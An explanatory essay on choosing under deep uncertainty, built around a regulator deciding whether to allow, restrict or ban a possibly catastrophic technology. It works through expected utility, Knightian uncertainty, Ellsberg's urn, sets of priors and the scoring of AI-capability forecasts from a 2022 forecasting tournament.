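# Deciding under deep uncertainty: maximin and precaution for catastrophic technology risks

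## Choosing without knowing the chances

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its simplest cases are games of chance, where a player can work out the odds before betting. A regulator ruling on a new technology that might cause a catastrophe often cannot work out the odds. The feared event may never have happened, and experts may give very different estimates or decline to give one. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have argued since the 1920s about how much difference this makes.

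### The regulator's table

Suppose the regulator can allow the technology, restrict it (allow it with safeguards), or ban it. Decision theorists call these options acts. The result of an act depends on facts the regulator cannot control, and each way those facts might turn out is called a state. Here the states are that the technology is benign, troublesome or catastrophic. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and the utility of an outcome is a number that measures how good or bad it is, counting lives and health as well as money.

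| | Benign | Troublesome | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 40 | −1000 |
| Restrict | 80 | 50 | −60 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter, so multiplying every entry by ten would change no decision. Ban scores 0 in every state because zero stands for the world without the technology. Safeguards reduce the payoff by 20 if the technology is benign, bring a gain of 10 if it is troublesome, and cut the loss in a catastrophe from 1000 to 60. Real safeguards might also make a catastrophe less likely, but to keep the arithmetic simple, the table includes their effect only in the payoffs and assumes that the regulator's choice doesn't change the probability of any state.

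A different act is best in each column. If one act were best in all three, the regulator could choose it without considering probabilities. Because none is, the choice depends on how much weight each column deserves. The usual approach is to weight each outcome by its probability. For each act, the regulator multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. This sum is the act's expected utility, and the regulator chooses the act with the highest one.

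Say that the regulator's scientists give the benign state a probability of 0.89, the troublesome state 0.10 and the catastrophic state 0.01. Then:

- Allow: 0.89 × 100 + 0.10 × 40 + 0.01 × (−1000) = 89 + 4 − 10 = 83
- Restrict: 0.89 × 80 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.01 × (−60) = 71.2 + 5 − 0.6 = 75.6
- Ban: 0

Allow has the highest expected payoff. If the probability of catastrophe rises to 5 percent and that of the benign state falls to 85 percent, Allow drops to 39 and Restrict only to 70, so Restrict becomes the best choice even though no payoff has changed. If the probability of the troublesome state stays at 10 percent, Allow and Restrict have equal expected payoffs when the probability of catastrophe is about 1.8 percent, and Ban overtakes Restrict only above 55 percent. So a regulator who cannot tell whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent or 2 percent cannot tell whether to allow the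 technology freely or insist on safeguards.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call this way of working "predict-then-act". They grant that it has served well in business, finance and engineering, and that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold. But they argue that the assumptions fail over long periods, because nobody knows how likely the decisive events are. A radical invention or a political revolution could outweigh everything else in the calculation. They add that asking experts does not help much, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised.

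### Knight and Keynes

The classic account of what the regulator lacks is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), by the American economist Frank Knight. Knight wanted to explain why firms make profits even though competition should push prices down to costs. His explanation relied on distinguishing three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die, without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the chance that a building will burn, but can count how many similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few other cases resemble this one closely enough to count, so the manufacturer has to rely on an estimate.

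Knight used "risk" for cases like the die and the fires, where the distribution of outcomes over a group of cases is known, and "uncertainty" for cases like the factory, where it isn't. The difference matters to a business because it can remove a risk by grouping cases. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the producer counts the breakages as a cost and passes it on to the customer. Fire insurance spreads losses across many owners in the same way. The manufacturer can't do this with the possible errors in his estimate, and Knight held that this unmeasurable uncertainty is the source of profit.

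The regulator is in the same position as the manufacturer, or a worse one if the catastrophe is large enough. An insurer can spread the loss of one building over the owners of thousands of undamaged ones, but a disaster that strikes everyone at once leaves nobody unaffected to share the loss.

Knight drew the line between risk and uncertainty less sharply than his reputation suggests. He thought that real cases range from a nearly uniform group of fire hazards to a nearly unique judgment, and that almost anything can be classed with something else if the standard of similarity is loose enough. The factory owner, for example, could ask what share of factory extensions succeed. Even a one-off event would count as a risk if someone could compute its odds.

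Knight's larger concession was that when a person considers a single decision in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person turns a degree of confidence into a ratio, so many successes in so many trials, and treats it like any other probability. Knight added that sensible people seldom regard a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision stakes their whole fortune or their life. A catastrophic technology looks like that exception. But the concession also means that Knight's distinction does not by itself give the regulator a new rule for choosing. The distinction shows that the figure of 1 percent may have no statistics behind it, not that the regulator should avoid using it.

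Sixteen years later the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) made a similar point about the distant future in *The General Theory of Employment*. This article, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 1937, answered critics whose comments the journal had printed the previous November. Some later writers mistakenly date the passage to 1921, the year of Knight's book and of Keynes's own *Treatise on Probability*.

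Keynes ranked his examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of any of these.

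People have to act anyway, and Keynes described how they do it. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience warrants. They also assume that current prices and opinion correctly sum up future prospects, and they copy the majority because they distrust their own judgment. A regulator might similarly reason that earlier technologies turned out well, that investors seem untroubled, or that other countries have already given approval. Keynes thought expectations formed this way were flimsy and liable to collapse suddenly, and he used this to explain the violent swings of investment. Like Knight, he was explaining how markets behave, and he left open what a person in this position ought to do.

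### From risk to ignorance

People often have some information about how likely an outcome is, even when they don't know its exact probability. They are in a worse position when they have no probabilities at all, and worse still when they don't know all the possible outcomes.

| Situation | What the decision-maker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The possible outcomes and the probability of each | Bottles bursting in a champagne cellar |
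| Bounded uncertainty | The possible outcomes and a range for the probability | A side effect that strikes between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000 patients |
| Knightian uncertainty | The possible outcomes only | Whether copper will be dearer or cheaper in twenty years |
| Ignorance | Only some of the possible outcomes | The effects of twentieth-century farming technology, as seen from 1900 |

Bounded uncertainty, in which only a range of probabilities is known, covers most cases between risk and complete ignorance. If five million people take the drug in the example, the range implies between 100 and 500 victims, which may be enough for a health ministry to decide. A range of 1.9 to 2.1 percent is risk for practical purposes, and one of 1 to 99 percent is hardly better than no information. Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the payoffs. With the probability of the troublesome state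 still at 0.10, a regulator who knows only that the probability of catastrophe is between 2 and 5 percent can choose Restrict, because it has the highest expected utility throughout that range. A range of 1 to 3 percent is narrower but less useful, because it includes the point at which the better option switches from Allow to Restrict.

Under Knightian uncertainty the regulator has the whole table and lacks only the probabilities for its columns, whereas under ignorance a column is missing. Knight touched on ignorance when he mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment. Lempert and colleagues recount a dispute in which critics of gloomy forecasts from the 1970s pointed out that a modeler at the end of the nineteenth century, using the same methods, would have predicted disaster for the twentieth, because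 nobody in 1900 could have foreseen the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops. The missing column may therefore be a favorable development, but whether it is good or bad, no calculation on the columns already in the table can allow for it.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), a handbook for planners, divides uncertainty more finely, into four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. Mail delivery is at Level 1, because the exact time is uncertain but nobody needs to measure that uncertainty. Choosing a line at the supermarket is at Level 2, where probabilities apply. At Level 3 there are a few plausible futures without probabilities, as when a driver leaves an umbrella in the trunk in case of rain. At Level 4, planners either face many plausible futures or know only that they do not know what could happen.

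### Deep uncertainty

Planners call that last level deep uncertainty. Under the standard definition, from Lempert and colleagues in 2003, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following: which models describe the forces that will shape the future, what probability distributions to put on the key variables in those models, and how to value the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an online introduction to the field, lists the same elements.

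Only the part about probability distributions corresponds to Knight's notion. Models are a separate source of trouble, as the tunnel under the English Channel shows. Marchau and colleagues report that most forecasts of its passenger traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price changes that ferry operators would make in response. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still did not carry the predicted number of passengers. More accurate probabilities for the variables in the forecasters' models would not have fixed those forecasts, because the rivals' behavior was not among the variables.

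The gloomy forecasts of the 1970s raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. They came from World3, the computer model of the world economy used in *Limits to Growth*. In the model, growth eventually exhausts resources, and the economy and population collapse. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise as a resource grows scarce and lead people to use less of it or find a substitute. With that mechanism included, the collapse might not occur. Lempert and colleagues observe that a model of the next hundred years can't be tested the way an engineer can test a model of a bridge against many bridges, so a critic can always say that it omits whatever will prove decisive.

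In the regulator's case, doubt about the model is doubt about the entries in the table. Suppose some engineers think the safeguards would hold the loss in a catastrophe to 60, while others think they would mostly fail, leaving a loss of 900. At a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, Restrict was the better act, with an expected utility of 70 against 39 for Allow. If the pessimistic engineers are right, Restrict's expected utility falls to 28 at the same probability, below Allow's, because the safeguards are almost as burdensome as before but protect hardly anyone.

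The definition also covers disagreement, which Knight's does not. One member of a committee may be sure that the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent and another that it is 20 percent. Neither faces Knightian uncertainty, since each can calculate the expected values, and the first will vote for Allow and the second for Restrict. But the committee has no agreed probability. Its members might also agree on every fact and still disagree about values, such as whether −1000 is low enough for the loss of a city. A shorter version of the definition leaves out disagreements about values. On that version, uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable the key inputs are. The shorter version is more useful here because it separates disputes about what will happen from disputes about what matters.

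Sources differ on how much must be unknown before uncertainty counts as deep. For Lempert and colleagues, missing probabilities are enough. On the handbook's scale, a decision table with three clear states and no probabilities would be at Level 3, one level below deep uncertainty.

The regulator must first settle whether the probabilities are really missing. Some theorists say they never are, because a person's willingness to bet always reveals a probability. If these theorists are wrong, the regulator needs a rule that can pick an act from the payoffs alone, and the candidate rules select different acts. Maximin, which compares only the worst outcome of each act, selects Ban. But if the technology would have proved benign, a ban forgoes 100 compared with allowing it outright, or 80 compared with allowing it with safeguards. The regulator must also judge when caution is worth that loss.

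## Whether a probability can always be assigned

A regulator who says that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe usually means that there are no statistics to calculate it from. Many economists and statisticians would answer that the regulator still has a subjective probability, a measure of confidence that people reveal through their choices. Knight came close to agreeing when he granted that a person facing a single decision turns confidence into a ratio.

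### Probabilities from bets

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, in 1931, separately proposed that betting could measure belief. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 30 cents, that person's probability for the event is 0.30.

People can name whatever prices they like, so the proposal needs a reason why the prices should behave like probabilities. The reason is that someone whose prices break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its denial. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true,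 and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person spends $1.02 and gets back $1. At 49 cents each, the person would sell both tickets to a bookmaker for 98 cents and have to pay out $1, so the two prices must add up to $1 to avoid a certain loss.

The same trick works on someone who adds probabilities wrongly. Suppose the regulator prices a ticket on the troublesome state at 10 cents, a ticket on the catastrophic state at 5 cents, and a ticket that pays in either state at 12 cents. The bookmaker sells the regulator the two separate tickets for 15 cents and buys the combined ticket from the regulator for 12. The payouts cancel, so the regulator loses 3 cents whatever happens.

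The statistician Leonard Savage gave the fullest version of this approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from preferences between acts instead of from prices. A person who would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if it stays dry must think rain is more likely. A lottery can turn such comparisons into numbers. If a person doesn't care which of 1,000 tickets is theirs, they give each ticket a probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose a regulator can then choose between a prize if the technology proves catastrophic and the same prize if any of 18 particular tickets wins. A regulator who prefers the prize for catastrophe must give it a probability above 1.8 percent. If the troublesome state has a probability of 10 percent, that is enough to make Restrict better than Allow. But a prize may be worth less to somebody after a catastrophe, in which case the choice will understate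 the probability.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy seven postulates, exactly one assignment of probabilities fits them, and the person chooses as though maximizing expected utility. The postulate that matters most here is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. Suppose the regulator is comparing two safeguards that would both yield 80 if the technology is benign. The choice should depend only on how they perform in the other two states, and should stay the same if a new tax lowers both benign payoffs to 60. Expected utility satisfies this principle because a shared payoff adds the same amount to both sums.

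The economist Milton Friedman concluded that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid. Following Savage, he wrote in 1976 that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagrees with Friedman's conclusion but accepts part of the reasoning. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein 2024) points out that people implicitly assign probabilities to events when they choose to drive instead of fly, or avoid a shop during a pandemic, and that regulators do the same when they make decisions about AI or the climate.

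### Ellsberg's urn

Savage offered his postulates as standards that people would want to meet once they had thought about them, though he did not claim that people always obey them. Daniel Ellsberg looked for cases where people would not want to meet them even after thinking about them. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and there are four possible bets on its color.

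| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose chances they know, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow. No probabilities *r*, *b* and *y* for the three colors fit both choices.

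1. Preferring red to black implies that *r* > *b*.
2. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*.
3. Subtracting *y* from both sides of the second inequality leaves *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first.

Since *r* is one third, these people would have to believe that the urn holds both fewer than 30 black balls and more than 30. They also break the sure-thing principle. The two pairs of bets differ only on yellow, where both narrow bets pay $0 and both wide bets pay $100, so the preference should not flip. Dislike of risk can't explain the flip, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who prefers more money to less should want the better chance of $100.

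Ellsberg called the missing information "ambiguity", and the preference for known chances is now called ambiguity aversion. A minority of his subjects chose the unknown chances both times. He thought their choices were no less reasonable, and no single set of probabilities fits those choices either.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Ellsberg put his questions to leading theorists and gave them time to reconsider. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu chose as Savage's postulates require. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Others, including Savage himself, violated the postulates and stood by their choices.

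Raiffa then made a strong case against the usual choices. In his example, a fair coin decides which bet a person gets. In the first package, heads brings the bet on red and tails the bet on black or yellow. In the second, heads brings the bet on black and tails the bet on red or yellow. Someone with the usual preferences likes the first package better whichever way the coin lands. But whatever color comes out of the urn, each package pays $100 on exactly one side of the coin. Both packages therefore offer an even chance of $100, so there is no reason to prefer either. Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the problem. The coin does remove the ambiguity, which is what people disliked about the original bets.

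According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that the usual choices may come from a sensible habit of assuming that whoever offers a bet may have rigged it. A player who suspects this will avoid the bets that the organizer could have fixed, and ordinary probabilities can describe this reasoning. The pattern has appeared in many experiments, though less often in some recent ones than its reputation suggests.

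Friedman's claim is false for people who choose this way and stand by it, because no single probability for black fits their choices, even if we only treat them as if they had one. A defender of Savage has to say that they ought to choose differently, and the sure-loss argument doesn't establish that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the argument assumes a link between how strongly people believe something and the odds at which they will bet. It also requires that a person will buy and sell at the same price. Someone who has no idea how many black balls there are might pay nothing for a $1 ticket on black and refuse to sell one for less than 67 cents. They would turn down bets at prices in between, so a bookmaker couldn't use those bets to make a sure profit.

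### Numbers that nobody would act on

The regulator might still name a single price. But the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argued in 1983 that getting someone to state a number doesn't justify acting on it. One could certainly persuade a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but, Elster asked, "would anyone even contemplate acting on the basis of this numerical magnitude?"

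Sunstein uses Elster's point against Friedman. An observer could infer subjective probabilities from the decisions Sunstein's two Labrador retrievers make about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. People who have to guess the color of a ball from an urn with unknown contents will guess, but their guess is not evidence of what the urn contains. Knight was writing about missing objective probabilities, so showing that people behave as if they had numbers doesn't refute him. For example, Sunstein sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years.

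Followers of Savage can reply that the regulator has to do something, and that refusing to state a probability only hides the one its choice implies. An expected-utility maximizer who gives the troublesome state a 10 percent probability will prefer Restrict to Allow only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 1.8 percent. It would be better to write that number down and let other people criticize it.

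This is a good reason to state the number, but not to believe it. Inferring the probability from the regulator's choice also depends on how the regulator chose. A regulator who bans the technology because its worst case is intolerable would appear to think a catastrophe is more than 55 percent likely, but may not believe that.

### Equal probabilities

A regulator with no evidence about the three states might apply the principle of insufficient reason, which is to assign equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one possibility more likely than another. With a probability of one third for each state, Restrict averages (80 + 50 − 60) ÷ 3, or 23.3. Allow averages −286.7 and Ban 0, so Restrict has the highest average.

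But the division into three states was somebody's choice. Suppose a colleague replaces the catastrophic state with three: an accident, sabotage and a slow failure that nobody notices in time, each with the payoffs of the old catastrophic column. Each of the five states now has a probability of one fifth, so Restrict averages (80 + 50 − 60 − 60 − 60) ÷ 5, or −10, and Ban wins. If the developer's lawyers instead list 48 different ways for the technology to be benign, there are 50 states, and Allow comes out just ahead.

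| Average payoff | Three states | Catastrophe split into 3 | Benign state split into 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | −286.7 | −572 | **76.8** |
| Restrict | **23.3** | −10 | 76.6 |
| Ban | 0 | **0** | 0 |

Each act comes out best in one column, although the columns are based on the same knowledge of the technology. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes the same problem with an urn of a hundred marbles of unknown colors. The probability of drawing black is 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic color words of English.

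Choosing a more natural list of states does not always help, because some quantities have two equally natural descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from climate science, in which how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls out describe essentially the same thing, since one is the inverse of the other. Suppose the ice takes between one and four hours to fall through the cloud. If every time in that range is equally likely, the probability that it takes less than two hours is 1/3. The speed then lies between a quarter of the cloud's depth per hour and the whole depth per hour. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the probability of the same event is 2/3.

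Equal probabilities are reasonable when there is evidence of symmetry. Vallinder repeats the philosopher James M. Joyce's example of a box of biased coins, in which each coin that favors heads is matched by one that favors tails equally. Someone who picks a coin at random can be confident that the probability of heads is one half without knowing that coin's bias. The regulator knows of no such balance between the benign and catastrophic states. Some defenders of the principle have found ways to choose the right list of possibilities in particular puzzles, but they are not close to having a method for technologies.

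### Sets of priors

A prior is a probability that a person holds before seeing new evidence. Instead of picking one prior arbitrarily, a person can keep all those that the evidence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set of priors to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities and together represent one person's beliefs. In Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3. They all value the bet on red at $33.33, while their values for the bet on black range from $0 to $66.67. A person who cares about the low end of the range has a reason to bet on red, and the same reasoning favors a bet on black or yellow over one on red or yellow.

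Keynes anticipated this idea. In a 1921 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he argued that the probability of an argument cannot always be given a number. He also observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds what he called weight. Suppose one coin has come up heads about half the time in a hundred tosses and another has never been tossed. A person with a single prior may well give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. A set of priors can distinguish them by assigning heads only 0.5 for the familiar coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the new one.

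Those who favor a single prior can answer that the difference appears later, because one more toss will barely change a person's opinion of the familiar coin but may greatly change their opinion of the new one. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on the familiar coin today. The width of the range also doesn't always measure the amount of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about a coin, their testimony adds evidence but leaves the range wide.

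Sets of probabilities also suit committees whose members disagree. Suppose two members agree that a technology's two safety systems would fail independently, but one puts each system's chance of failure at 1/3 and the other puts it at 2/3. Averaging their opinions gives each system a 1/2 chance of failing, so if the failures were independent, both systems would fail 1/4 of the time. But the members' figures for a double failure are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. The averaged opinion therefore treats the two failures as correlated, which both members reject. Keeping both opinions in a set avoids this.

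If the regulator's set of priors runs from 1 to 5 percent, some priors favor Allow (by 7.4 points at 1 percent) and others favor Restrict (by 31 points at 5 percent). This is different from a tie, because adding one point to Allow would break a tie but would leave these priors in disagreement.

### Learning from evidence

A regulator who starts with no opinion should be able to form one as results come in, but this can fail if the regulator starts with a set of priors. Suppose that a technology is either safe or prone to catastrophe, and that it is ten times as likely to pass a trial if it is safe. After one successful trial, a prior probability of 50 percent that it is prone to catastrophe falls to 9 percent, but a prior of 99 percent falls only to 91 percent, and a prior of 99.9 percent only to 99 percent. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 100 percent, it will still contain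 99 percent after any number of trials, and its range will never narrow.

The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by this, because he thought that complete ignorance is a trivial starting point and that priors only slightly less extreme can lead to useful conclusions. If the set runs only from 1 to 99 percent, three successful independent trials lower its upper end to 9 percent, which supports his view. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

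Vallinder objects that this undermines the reason for using sets. People adopted them to avoid going beyond the evidence, and before the trials there was no evidence against 99.9 percent. Stopping at 99 percent is therefore arbitrary, much like picking a single number. Vallinder also argues that the problem affects almost every belief, because anyone who includes all the priors compatible with the evidence will start with the extreme ones. The solution is to admit that the choice of set is partly subjective. This makes a set harder to defend as the only honest response to thin evidence, although it may still be less arbitrary than a single number.

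Someone with a set of priors may even prefer to avoid information. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that for someone with a single prior who maximizes expected utility, free evidence never lowers the expected result, because they can ignore it or use it to make a better choice. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that this can fail for someone with a set of priors. In its example, two urns hold ten marbles each, and between them there are ten black and ten white marbles in an unknown split. A fair coin selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before anyone knows which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, because each of the twenty marbles is equally likely to be drawn. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so it is worth taking.

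Now suppose the player can find out for free which urn it is. That urn might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the probability of black widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect philosophers call dilation. The bet's expected value now runs from −1 to 3. Gamma-maximin ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities, so a player who follows it will refuse the bet and end up with 0. If the player foresees this, they would pay up to 1 not to be told. A regulator who reasoned this way might pay to prevent a safety study.

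Bradley and Steele blame the decision rule and keep the set of priors. They favor a more permissive rule that rules out an option only if another is better on every prior in the set. That rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid evidence, but it sometimes allows it, so its guarantee is weaker than Good's theorem. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, defend dilation. They show that rational people can become less opinionated as evidence comes in under a much wider class of theories, not just those that use sets of priors. Dilation also has a sensible explanation in the urn example. Learning which urn was used is informative on any prior that doesn't make black equally likely in both, but the priors differ on which urn makes black more likely.

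Another objection is that a person without exact probabilities might miss a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain 5. But a person whose priors for heads run from 0 to 1 might refuse each bet, and Elga concluded that probabilities should be exact. Other philosophers found rules for sets of priors that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule they proposed gives odd advice in other cases, and no rule has won general agreement.

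### Whether the number exists or has support

Savage's theory and Elster's objection are compatible. If a regulator's preferences satisfy the postulates, the regulator has a probability for catastrophe, and that probability is a fact about the regulator. In the earlier example, one committee member thought a catastrophe 0.1 percent likely and another thought it 20 percent likely. Both can be consistent, and no bookmaker can make a sure profit from either alone. A bookmaker could make a sure profit from the pair by buying a ticket on catastrophe cheaply from the first member and selling it to the second for 20 cents. So if the committee wants to act as one body, it has a reason to agree on a price, but the betting argument doesn't help it choose one.

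People who bet their own money on a hunch don't need to justify it to anybody. But a regulator imposes either a ban or a danger on people who may not share its hunch, and they can reasonably ask what it is based on. A fire insurer can answer with records of similar buildings, while the regulator may have only a consistent opinion.

How much support a probability needs depends on the decision. Sunstein, who defends Knight, still thinks that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare in regulation, and that officials can often say something like "above 1 percent but below 5". A range like that is enough for some decisions. But if the probability of the troublesome state is still 10 percent, the range is too wide for the regulator, because it includes the point where Restrict starts to rank above Allow.

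## How well forecasts of AI capability can be given probabilities

A regulator who has to defend a probability will want evidence for it, and past forecasts about AI show how much evidence can be available. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people for the probability that AI systems will be able to do various things, and some of these forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Most of them are about capabilities rather than catastrophes, but a regulator would struggle to judge how dangerous AI will be in 2030 without some idea of what it will be able to do by then.

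A forecast probability deserves more trust if it passes four tests:

- The forecasters, or their method, did well on earlier questions that have resolved, meaning that the outcome is known.
- Different methods that use different evidence give similar probabilities.
- The probability stays about the same when somebody rewords the question.
- The process that produced the past trend is still working in the same way.

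A fire insurer's estimate of the fire risk for a class of houses passes all of these tests. The insurer can check last year's rates against this year's claims, and rival insurers with separate records arrive at similar rates. The estimated risk is the same whether the insurer is asked how many houses will burn or how many will survive. Houses will also catch fire next year for much the same reasons as this year.

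### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many questions, and even well-calibrated forecasts may not be useful. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

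The logarithmic score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell one case from another. A forecaster's penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is zero for a probability of 100 percent, 0.69 for 50 percent, 2.3 for 10 percent, and infinite for 0 percent.

Under this rule, people do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 10 percent chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.33. Reporting 1 percent to look decisive would raise it to about 0.47.

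In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, had given it 2.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The logarithmic penalties are −ln(0.086), or about 2.5, for the experts and −ln(0.023), or about 3.8, for the superforecasters.

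The result doesn't prove either figure wrong, since events with a probability of 2.3 percent happen about once in every 43 tries. It can only favor one forecast over another. The medal was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' figure, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favor that figure by nearly four to one. Twenty similar questions with the answer "no" would cancel this advantage, because on each one the penalty would be 0.02 for the superforecasters and 0.09 for the experts.

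### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and were paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organizers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who are accurate on short-run questions tend to hold particular views about the long run. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

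Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, with the logarithmic penalty in brackets. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (2.4) | 21.4% (1.5) |
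| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (2.6) | 25% (1.4) |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% (1.6) | 43.5% (0.8) |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (3.8) | 8.6% (2.5) |

The four surprises in the table, all in the same direction, are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. All four outcomes depended on how fast large language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that in 2022 was likely to get every one wrong. Treating the outcomes as independent would make the forecasts look much worse, because the combination would then be a 1-in-32,000 event by the superforecasters' figures and a 1-in-500 event by the experts'.

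The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least thirty times too high.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored the formulas, because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't occur or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.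 There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but no such evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including human extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy was scored on only 38 questions, so luck may have hidden a weak relationship. But forecasters who disagreed widely about the long run had done about equally well on the short run, so a regulator would have no reason to prefer one side's long-run estimates based on its record.

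### The expert panel

The tournament collected its forecasts once, before ChatGPT existed. The same institute now runs a monthly survey, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. For many quantities, panelists give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25 percent and a 75 percent chance of falling below. This makes calibration easier to check, because about half of all outcomes should fall between the 25 and 75 percent values if the forecasts are well calibrated.

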